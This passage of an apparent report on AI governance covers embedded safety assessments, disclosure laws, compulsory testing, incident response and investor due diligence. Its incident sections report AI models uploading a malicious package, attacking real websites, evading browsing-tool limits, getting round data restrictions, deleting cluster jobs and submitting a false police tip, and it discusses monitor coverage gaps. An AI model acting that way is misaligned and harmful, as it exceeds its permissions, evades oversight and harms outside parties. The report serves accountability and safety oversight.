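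The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company may fix a fault quietly, either to avoid embarrassment or because describing the repair would help attackers. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings, and the study's results would be the same. OpenAI's claim that government testing improved its systems suggests that some quiet fixes happen, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so.

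An outsider who reports a danger usually cannot find out whether the developer dealt with it. The developer could fix this with little effort by publishing a list of significant findings, each marked "fixed", "rejected" (with the reason) or "still open". For sensitive repairs, it could describe the work in general terms and let the person who found the fault confirm that the repair works.

### GovAI's plan for assessors inside the company

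Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, proposed in September 2026 that frontier developers should host "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. For AI, the proposal starts with three areas:

- Monitoring of the AI agents that the company uses internally. Assessors would check whether monitors cover the important activity and catch harmful behaviour, and whether staff follow up the alerts.
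- Security controls and permissions for those agents. Assessors would find out what the agents are forbidden to do and whether they can get round the restrictions.
- Alignment. Assessors would look for behaviour such as deception throughout a model's life, and judge whether today's training methods are likely to work on more capable models.

The assessors should have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and the company should explain any refusal. Charnock and colleagues want the assessment to run continuously, because models and the systems around them keep changing. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least quarterly, covering their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would state whether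 the redactions mattered to their conclusions.

A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government if everything else failed. The company would also publish which recommendations it meant to adopt and report on its progress. This last requirement addresses the gap that the Belfer study found, perhaps because Stephen Casper worked on both the study and this proposal.

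Developers worry most that outside assessors will leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, supervised rooms and a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. Some American bank examiners must already wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Under rules like these, an assessor might pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to leave for a rival straight away.

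They also suggest that contracts could reassure developers by letting a company withdraw before the findings come out. This seems a mistake, because a company would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad, so readers would mostly see good ones. If a contract has an exit clause, the assessors should at least be free to announce that the company used it.

### Promises and pilots

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, which is much less than a commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI had each hosted one short assessment before these promises, and they have since started or agreed to more:

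| Assessor and host | When | Size and length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July and August | Six days on site | The Hugging Face break-in |
| METR at Anthropic | From October | Six people | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Announced in November | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer |
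| Transluce at OpenAI | From December | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests |

OpenAI also signed up METR, for work on alignment and monitoring, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

Anthropic seems to have kept its promise fairly well so far. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions, as it did for METR's study of how much AI speeds up research, but METR was free to disclose that it had done so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

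OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that most staff need OpenAI's approval before discussing anything substantial with Apollo's team, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

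Apollo is also not allowed to publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. That seems right, although OpenAI did all of this voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent a definite finding.

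### Trying out a method on ordinary AI systems

Most organisations that use AI will never have METR assess them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a check that an outside professional could apply to almost any AI system. The team calls it "assurance", a term from accounting. An audit mainly checks results after the fact, whereas assurance also covers the process that produced them and can begin while there is still time to change the system.

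The assessor first works out who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding why to build the system to monitoring it in use. They then interview the people involved, including users and those the system affects, and examine the data, the model and the test results. A scoring guide called a maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage. The assessor rates both how carefully people did the work and how good the results were, then writes a report recommending improvements.

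Kim and colleagues tried the method on a system that a large private company was using to tag business documents and on one that a public agency was using to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI auditing, assurance or governance. The method was usable in both organisations and identified problems specific to each system. The trial also showed that assessors need some freedom to adapt the procedure, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

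This evidence is encouraging but limited. The people who designed the method also carried out both trials, and they know it better than an ordinary assessor would. The six experts judged how usable the method looked but did not apply it to a system. Nobody has yet compared systems that went through the process with similar ones that didn't, so it is unclear whether the recommendations make systems safer. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

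### What the law makes developers show

| Rules | What the public sees | What the authorities see | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Not compulsory, but large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Information for a new state oversight office | Not compulsory |
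| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | The full framework and a report on each model | Independent evaluators must test the model, with some exceptions |

All three apply only to the most advanced models or their developers, and all three provide for reporting serious incidents. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties bind them whether or not they sign. The code's main exceptions cover models similar to one already shown to be safe and cases where the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI uses a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of both California and the EU.

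Illinois goes further than California or New York. Charnock and colleagues note that its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

California's SB 53 relies heavily on what companies choose to write. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. This is meant to produce evidence for later laws, since a law passed too early may entrench a bad policy and one passed too late may leave the public unprotected.

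A year after SB 53 passed, much of the system for outside checks still has to be built. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs more qualified evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. The state also has to settle how detailed a company's framework must be, because a regulator can easily catch a company that promised to test every model for 30 days and stopped after ten, but can do little about one that promised "appropriate" testing.

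The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in the world, but no law entitles them to see a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in British rules. It also lists the absence of independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment and training, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop a dangerous activity. The MPs also want stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as the publication of a model's weights, and better protection for whistleblowers.

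The committee presents all this as a way to help the economy, because people will not adopt AI they don't trust. That may be true, but trust isn't a very good measure of a safety rule, because a weak test with an official stamp could raise public trust as much as a strong one.

### Microsoft's case for compulsory testing

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft called for American legislation to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that nobody in the industry controls the AI race or feels "fully accountable" for dealing with it, according to Giella's *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (2026). Each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone, so a duty that binds them all removes part of the pressure. Smith also said that voluntary disclosure was not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft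 president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes three layers of checks: testing by the developer, assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the gravest risks. It argues that the most advanced models need direct government scrutiny because their abilities may be new and governments hold sensitive data that would help to judge them. The results should then affect how a government responds, which could start with demanding more information or better safeguards and go as far as restricting a developer's access to computing power.

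Voluntary schemes can put more careful developers at a disadvantage, because a company that invites assessors in risks publicity and lawsuits that it could avoid by keeping them out. Charnock and colleagues raise this only as a warning about voluntary schemes, but it is also another argument for making assessment compulsory.

The most obvious objection is cost, which Microsoft could bear much more easily than a start-up could. A large company that asks for regulation may be hoping to burden its smaller competitors. Limiting the duty to a handful of the most advanced models mostly addresses both concerns, since a company that can afford to train one can usually afford to have it tested.

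Testing may also slow releases. With its biology block in place, the invented model is worth about $4.4 billion a year after subtracting expected harms, so a two-week delay would cost about $170 million. The remaining pandemic risk costs $400 million a year. If the government's tests led to repairs that cut this risk by a fifth, they would save $80 million a year and cover the cost of the delay in a little over two years. The tests would cost far less if officials ran them while the developer was still running its own.

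Secrecy is harder to deal with. A government laboratory that holds several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. Officials may classify their results, so that the public learns only that a model passed. And a government that can delay a release could use that power against a company it dislikes. Secure testing on the developer's own premises would reduce the risk of spying, and published criteria with a right of appeal would reduce the risk of abuse, but some secrecy is unavoidable in tests for biological weapons.

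The most serious objection seems to be that governments lack the capacity for this work. Few people can do it, and the companies pay them well. Microsoft answers that governments needn't start from nothing, because they can build on industry's existing methods and recognise one another's tests. That would help with the shortage, but it would also make officials more dependent on methods that the companies designed. The law would also have to specify what happens when an overstretched agency misses its deadline. If the release could then go ahead, a government could abolish the safeguard by cutting the agency's budget, but if it had to wait, the same cut would stop the industry's releases. A sensible compromise might be to let a limited release go ahead while a full release waits.

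Some of the people who fear AI most also dislike testing regimes. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that these regimes shift the burden of proof away from AI companies and that evaluators are less independent than they claim. The first complaint is fair if a developer may proceed whenever testers fail to find a danger. But a law can avoid this by requiring the developer to make the case that the model is safe, and using government tests to check it.

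### How a check fails

When a company picks its own assessor, the result can be misleading even if the assessor is honest. Suppose the hypothetical developer privately asks four biologists for the yearly chance of a pandemic, and they answer 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average of the four implies an expected loss of $3.15 billion a year. If the developer hires only the most optimistic biologist, the published expected loss is $100 million a year.

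Money can have a similar effect more slowly, because an evaluator with one big client will want to keep that client. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that rules out payment that depends on the findings and "other significant commercial business" with the company. The signatories also ask for several evaluators instead of one, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

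Not every outside assessment would count as independent. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture, a consulting firm, already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Screening staff for security risks is reasonable if the company has to give a reason for each rejection and the evaluator may publish the number of rejections. A regulator could remove more of the conflict of interest by assigning assessors and paying them from a levy on all developers.

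A company can also weaken a finding by controlling its publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required testers to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. The newer agreements are better, since Transluce has editorial control and can disclose when redactions affect its conclusions. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. It will, however, give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

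A lack of time may be the easiest failure to overlook, because a rushed test and a thorough one can both end with "no problems found". During their six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved in the break-in, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The invented developer plans to have outsiders attack its biology block. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the block has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the testers have a 10% chance of finding it each day. After five days without success, the chance of a flaw falls only from 50% to 37%. After 30 days, it falls to about 4%. The developer had decided to reverse the release if testers got past the block within a week, but a week is too short for their failure to mean much. It should give them a month, and the testers' report should state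 how many days they had.

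## Monitoring, reporting and repairing harm after the decision

Once the hypothetical developer releases its model, it starts to get evidence that testing could not provide. Customers may find uses that nobody expected, and programmers may save less time than the sales team promised. The last three of the OECD's six due diligence steps cover this stage, when a company tracks the results, tells people about them, and remedies any harm.

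### Planning the response before release

The OECD recommends writing a response plan before deployment, so that staff know immediately who does what when they discover a serious fault. The plan lists the events that would require a correction and the signs that would reveal them. It names the response team, specifies which decisions each member can make and which are automated, and states how binding the plan is. The team needs lawyers, communications staff and outside experts as well as engineers.

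One possible correction is to suspend the system. The OECD suggests having a process for authorising its return, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders, and a high bar for any model that has proved capable of causing harm. If no repair is good enough, the company should consider alternatives such as retiring the model. In extreme cases recovery may be impossible. For example, a developer can't recall a model whose weights it has published.

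Suspension is also expensive. The hypothetical release is worth $4.9 billion a year to customers, so a week without it would cost them about $94 million. The plan should therefore include smaller steps, such as switching off a single feature.

A suspension needs a condition for ending it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved some teams to other work during the pause, and that each team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old role.

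### What to track

Under the tracking step, a company checks whether its safety measures are working, looks for risks it overlooked, and reviews whether the risks it accepted earlier are still acceptable. The OECD asks companies to consult affected communities on whether the system has got better or worse, and to verify that customers and suppliers have reduced harms as promised. The guidance covers a system's performance but not whether it delivered the promised benefits, so a company has to add that check itself.

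The hypothetical developer could track four things:

| What it tracks | What it expected | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harms: successful ransom attacks | About 1.2 a year | Four or more in a year |
| Near misses: failed ransom attempts | About 50 a quarter | 75 or more in a quarter |
| Safeguard failures: gaps in the biology block | None | Any gap that staff can't explain within a day |
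| Benefits: hours saved per programmer | 100 a year | Fewer than 84 a year |

Near misses give an earlier warning than harms because they are more common. If the original estimate is right, there is about a 3% chance of four or more successful attacks in a year, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of 75 failed attempts in a quarter. The developer can also count the failed attempts after three months instead of waiting a year.

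The last row could give the developer reason to reverse the decision even if nothing goes wrong. At 84 hours, the benefits fall to about $4.1 billion a year, which is roughly the expected harm if the head of biosecurity is right. Below that, the release would no longer meet the developer's rule for going ahead.

A count of AI-assisted attacks doesn't show how many would have happened anyway. In its threat intelligence report for September, Anthropic (2026) tries to measure how much more harm criminals did with AI than they could have done without it, by looking at the speed, scale and depth of their attacks.

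Monitors can also miss most of what happens. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic's monitors checked all of some internal traffic but only 0.2% of the kind in which its models' recent cyber incidents had occurred. If a model took 100 suspicious actions in that traffic and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would have an 18% chance of checking any of them.

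In another incident, an AI agent that nobody was monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### When a new fact reopens the decision

Suppose outside testers have attacked the hypothetical developer's biology block for 30 days without success, leaving a 4% chance that it has a serious flaw. Two months after release, a customer reports that the model explained how to grow a dangerous virus, although that customer should not have access to advanced biology. The developer thinks a serious flaw would lead to such a report within two months 90% of the time. If the block is sound, there is still a 5% chance of a mistaken report.

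- Flaw and a report: 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.6%
- No flaw and a mistaken report: 0.96 × 0.05 = 4.8%

The chance of a serious flaw is now 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 4.8), or 43%. The report is still probably a mistake, but the developer can't ignore it. If a flaw would make the block useless, the head of biosecurity's estimate of the yearly chance of a pandemic rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 1,500. The developer had written down that it would reverse the release if this estimate went above 1 in 2,100.

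The developer's own estimate rises only from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 15,000, which would still justify the release, so the decision is reopened because of the recorded dissent.

The developer can reopen a decision quickly. It could refuse all questions about biology for two days while engineers investigate. If they find that the customer was a vetted laboratory using a new account, the estimate can return to roughly its earlier level.

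The absence of problem reports should also count as evidence. Two months without one would lower the chance of a flaw from 4% to about 0.4%, but only if the reporting system works.

### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so no warnings reached reviewers.

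Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of them.

Anthropic had no log of warnings, so it had to search the conversations themselves. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. According to Constantin, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

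Anthropic also argued that a would-be attacker would need repeated help over several weeks. This is only partly reassuring, because the contractors had plenty of opportunity, averaging about 2,700 exchanges each. But a long project would also have left more transcripts to find. If the search caught only half of dangerous transcripts, a project that produced ten of them would go undetected about one time in 1,000. Mowshowitz objects that one conversation could be enough for someone held up by a single problem. The same search would miss that conversation half the time.

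Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". A safeguard had been missing for 50,000 people, and Anthropic's main concern was that this gap made other undiscovered mistakes more likely. Mowshowitz thinks this was the right thing to worry about. Correcting the old rating was also right, even though Anthropic found no harm, because readers of the February report had relied on the safeguard.

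If staff had tested every route to the model once a week with a harmless message that the classifiers were supposed to block, they would probably have noticed the fault within days.

### From "very low" to "low"

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

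Anthropic had disclosed some of these incidents on 30 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

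ai.rud.is names a different event as the main reason for the new rating: the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to promote malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets without human direction. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report.

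Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it was now less certain. This was sensible, because a company should trust a safety argument less when models do something the argument gave little reason to expect, even if the company can't yet say which part is wrong.

Mowshowitz doubts that the arguments ever supported a rating of "very low". He notes that one of the eight claims behind the rating is that the risk of deliberately built-in misalignment is "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He is right about that. He would lean towards "medium" himself.

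Later evidence made the incidents look somewhat worse. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic maintains that the misbehaviour was narrow because the models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they did.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the company's responses, a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

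### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on random web pages as part of an automated exercise. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone.

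Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

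Anthropic disclosed the tip two days later along with other incidents. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company's models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on paid data and used link shorteners to evade the limits of a browsing tool. The report describes the real-world impact as "minimal". Anthropic notified every government agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

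"Minimal" fairly describes what happened, but Anthropic was partly lucky. If the website had not treated the tip as spam, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person. A company should record a near miss like this together with the harm it could have done. Otherwise, its estimates of harm will depend on whether other people's safeguards happened to work. The police are also right about the delay, because a false statement is harder to correct once investigators have relied on it.

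*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". A numerical threshold would make this condition easier to check. For example, Anthropic could stage 60 incidents and require the monitors to catch all of them. Monitors that catch only 95% of incidents would pass that test less than 5% of the time.

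### Whom to tell, and when

In the communication step, the OECD asks companies to publish the significant harms and risks they have found, what they are doing about them and by when, and any remedy they have provided. Developers should also disclose incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. When a company causes or contributes to a harm, it should promptly give the people affected relevant information in a form they can use. It may withhold some commercially sensitive or security-related details.

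Public and private reports can follow different timetables. Anthropic had good reasons not to name the organisations in its October report, since some had asked it not to and the details could have exposed weaknesses in their systems. But those reasons don't apply to a private warning. A developer could promise to contact anyone affected within three days of discovering an incident, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause, and publish a fuller account later.

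Disclosing mistakes can hurt a company. Mowshowitz found several of the failures in the August report alarming, but he gave Anthropic credit for revealing things it could have kept quiet. If journalists and regulators punish only the companies that disclose their mistakes, other companies will learn to say less.

### What a remedy can be

The aim of remediation, in the OECD's guidance, is to put people back where they would have been without the harm. It lists five forms, which a company can combine:

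- **Restitution** restores what someone lost, such as a benefit payment that a faulty system cancelled.
- **Compensation** covers losses that people can put a price on, including medical costs and lost earnings.
- **Rehabilitation** provides medical, psychological, legal or social help.
- **Satisfaction** includes admitting the facts, apologising and punishing those responsible.
- **Guarantees of non-repetition** range from a change of policy to shutting the system down.

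People can seek a remedy through the courts, an ombudsman, the company's own complaints process or a National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's rules for business. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should provide a remedy or help with one. A company that is only linked to the harm through a customer or supplier should press that business to do so. But if it keeps supplying the customer and does nothing about the risk, it may, over time, become a contributor itself.

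### Harm that nobody can put right

A company that is willing to compensate victims may not know which ones its model harmed. The hypothetical developer expects its model, even with safeguards, to raise the number of successful ransom attacks from 1 to 1.18 a year. There is therefore only about a 15% chance (0.18 ÷ 1.18) that any given attack would not have happened without the model. No victim could show that they would probably have been spared without it, so a court that required such proof would award nothing. The developer could instead pay 15% of every victim's loss into a fund. In an average year, these payments would match the $90 million in losses that it expects the model to add.

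When many people each lose a little, handling their claims can cost more than the harm itself. If a faulty update wastes five minutes for each of 500,000 programmers, the total loss is about $4.2 million, but each person loses only about $8. Few would fill in a form for that, so the developer could credit every account automatically.

Sometimes the victims are unknown because the harm has not happened yet. If a contractor had learned something dangerous during Anthropic's eleven-month gap, the people at risk would be strangers who might not be harmed until years later. A company in that position has nobody to compensate, but it can keep the evidence, warn the authorities and close the gap.

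Some harm can't be undone. The OECD gives the example of a chatbot that recommends self-harm. If a user dies as a result, the company can apologise, support the family and change the system, but restitution is impossible.

Compensation also fails for the largest disasters. Suppose the invented developer is worth $50 billion and would lose all of it after a pandemic that cost the world $10 trillion. If the chance of this is 1 in 25,000 each year, the company's expected loss is $2 million a year, while the world's is $400 million. A developer that budgeted only for what it might have to pay would undervalue prevention by a factor of 200. It should base its safeguards budget on the full $400 million and spend first on preventing harms it could never repair.

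## Due diligence by investors, suppliers and customers

The hypothetical developer depends on others to release its model. Investors paid for the training, a cloud provider rents it the computers, and customers provide its revenue. Any of them can ask how the model may affect other people and make their money or services conditional on the answer.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

What the OECD expects an organisation to do about a harm depends on how the organisation is involved in it.

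| Involvement | When it applies | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own actions produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred |
| Contributing | It substantially helps or encourages someone else to cause the harm, or its actions and theirs cause it together | Stop its own part, remedy its contribution, and press the others to reduce the rest |
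| Direct linkage | The harm is connected to its operations, products or services through a business partner | Press the partner to prevent or reduce the harm |

In one of the OECD's scenarios, a company designs software that monitors workers through cameras and emails and flags tiredness or frequent complaints about the employer. It sells the software to a firm that authorities have reportedly fined for union-busting and for monitoring staff without consent. The firm uses the software to help decide which suspected union organisers to dismiss. The firm causes the harm, and the software company contributes to it because the intended use was likely to hurt people, the design lacked safeguards, and the customer had a bad record. When the academic institution mentioned earlier misused the same software, the seller did not contribute to the harm, because it had no reason to expect the misuse.

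In another scenario, a company developing AI to detect skin cancer is directly linked to harm suffered by workers at the supplier that sells it training images. The workers label thousands of images, some of them graphic. Many report damage to their mental health, and the supplier offers no support.

A company has an incentive to describe itself as only linked to a harm, because it then has no duty to pay for a remedy. If a gang used the hypothetical developer's model for a ransom attack, the developer could say it was only linked to the harm through a customer. That claim would be hard to defend if the developer knew of a gap in its safeguards and left it open. The cloud provider would probably only be linked at first, but it could become a contributor if it learned of the gap and kept renting out computers without objecting.

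### What to ask a developer

The OECD suggests that suppliers, including investors, and users ask a high-risk developer for six kinds of information:

- the standards it has promised to follow
- the significant harms and risks it has found
- how it decides which of them to address first
- what it has done or will do about them, with dates where possible
- how it tracks whether its measures work
- how it provides remedies or cooperates in them

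A developer could answer all six questions in general terms, so it helps to add more specific ones. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes some for investors. Who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, and who can override it? What happens to managers who bypass a safeguard? Has the finance chief worked out what a 90-day delay would cost? If the invented developer had $600 million in cash and would lose $250 million a month during a pause, it would run out of money in less than 90 days, so even a sincere promise to pause would be worth little.

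A cloud provider could ask how large the next training run will be, how the developer protects the model's weights, and who can stop the run at night. A customer needs to know which version of the model it is buying and how that version performed on similar work. Sharma also advises customers to negotiate notice of any material change to the promised protections, a right to have problems fixed, and a way out of the contract where feasible.

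### When the developer refuses

A developer's refusal to disclose information is sometimes reasonable, because details of a safeguard can help people get round it. The OECD suggests confidential arrangements, such as a non-disclosure agreement or disclosure to a trusted industry body. Meanwhile, the organisation can consult academic studies, safety ratings, reports by campaign groups and external assessments, and keep asking the developer to disclose more.

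A developer's refusal to answer a question is also evidence. Suppose 20% of developers have weak safeguards, and 80% of those refuse to answer a question about their safeguards, compared with 20% of the others. A refusal then raises the probability that a developer has weak safeguards from 20% to 50%. If the developer still refuses after the buyer offers to sign a confidentiality agreement, the probability should rise further, because confidentiality is then a less likely reason for the refusal.

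### Using influence before leaving

The OECD advises organisations to use their influence on a business partner before ending the relationship. They can raise concerns with the partner's senior managers or board, write expectations into contracts, offer longer contracts in return for better conduct, or take the matter to regulators. A company that has already sold a product can restrict updates, customer support or access to the servers that the product needs. It can also warn the partner that it may end the relationship.

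An organisation should leave only as a last resort, when these efforts have failed or have no prospect of working, or when the harm is too severe. It should first consider what harm leaving might do. For example, a hospital that suddenly switched off a useful diagnostic tool could hurt its patients.

Some organisations cannot leave a business partner, because only a few companies make advanced chips or general-purpose models. The OECD recommends that they report the problem internally, keep monitoring the partner, and revisit the decision when circumstances change. They may also want to explain publicly why they are staying.

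The small number of suppliers makes checking easier. The OECD calls companies "control points" when many other businesses depend on them, and suggests checking whether they carry out due diligence. This gives "some comfort" without a separate check on every company in the chain. But dependent customers usually have little influence. A hospital that pays $300,000 a year provides less than a thousandth of 1% of the income of a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue. Even 500 such hospitals acting together would provide only about 0.4%, although their combined $150 million would probably be enough to get a meeting with the developer.

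Investors can have more influence, particularly early in a company's life. In the OECD's examples, they first consider harms to others when analysing a company, raise concerns privately and work with other investors. If that fails, they can file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors, or sell their shares and say publicly why.

Some evidence suggests that pressure from investors works. Since 2022, a coalition of investors has contacted 44 large companies, focusing on those without public principles for AI. The OECD reports that this helped push 14 more companies to announce principles. However, publishing principles costs a company almost nothing, so this is weak evidence on whether investors could persuade a company to delay a profitable model.

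### Governing AI through markets

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence can make AI safer by attaching a financial cost to risk. Insurers can charge careless companies more, audits reveal problems, large buyers can set standards in their contracts, and investors can move their money to safer companies. These pressures can also adapt faster than legislation.

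The paper uses commercial property insurance as an example. When insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Cyber insurance has begun to work similarly, with lower premiums for companies with good security.

Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI investment as:

Risk-adjusted value = expected return − (λ × standard deviation)

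The standard deviation measures how much the return could vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a project has an expected return of $100 million and a standard deviation of $60 million. Safeguards would cost $5 million and cut the standard deviation to $40 million.

| Investor | Value without safeguards | Value with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (λ = 0.5) | $70m | $75m |
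| Caught up in a boom (λ = 0.1) | $94m | $91m |

Of the two investors, only the cautious one wants the safeguards. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that λ is low when people are excited about AI, which means market discipline is weakest when companies are building fastest.

The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. For the invented developer, this harm includes the $400 million a year that its pandemic risk is expected to cost the world. Insurance could correct this if the developer had to pay for the damage and could buy enough cover. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Many companies also build on the same few models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

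Tomei and colleagues want standardised disclosures about AI systems so that insurers and investors can compare them. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

Buyers and investors may also have little reason to press for safety if they profit from speed. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst tells investors to look for safety incidents and testing, and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Both are sensible for a shareholder to watch, but the second treats safety as a cost.

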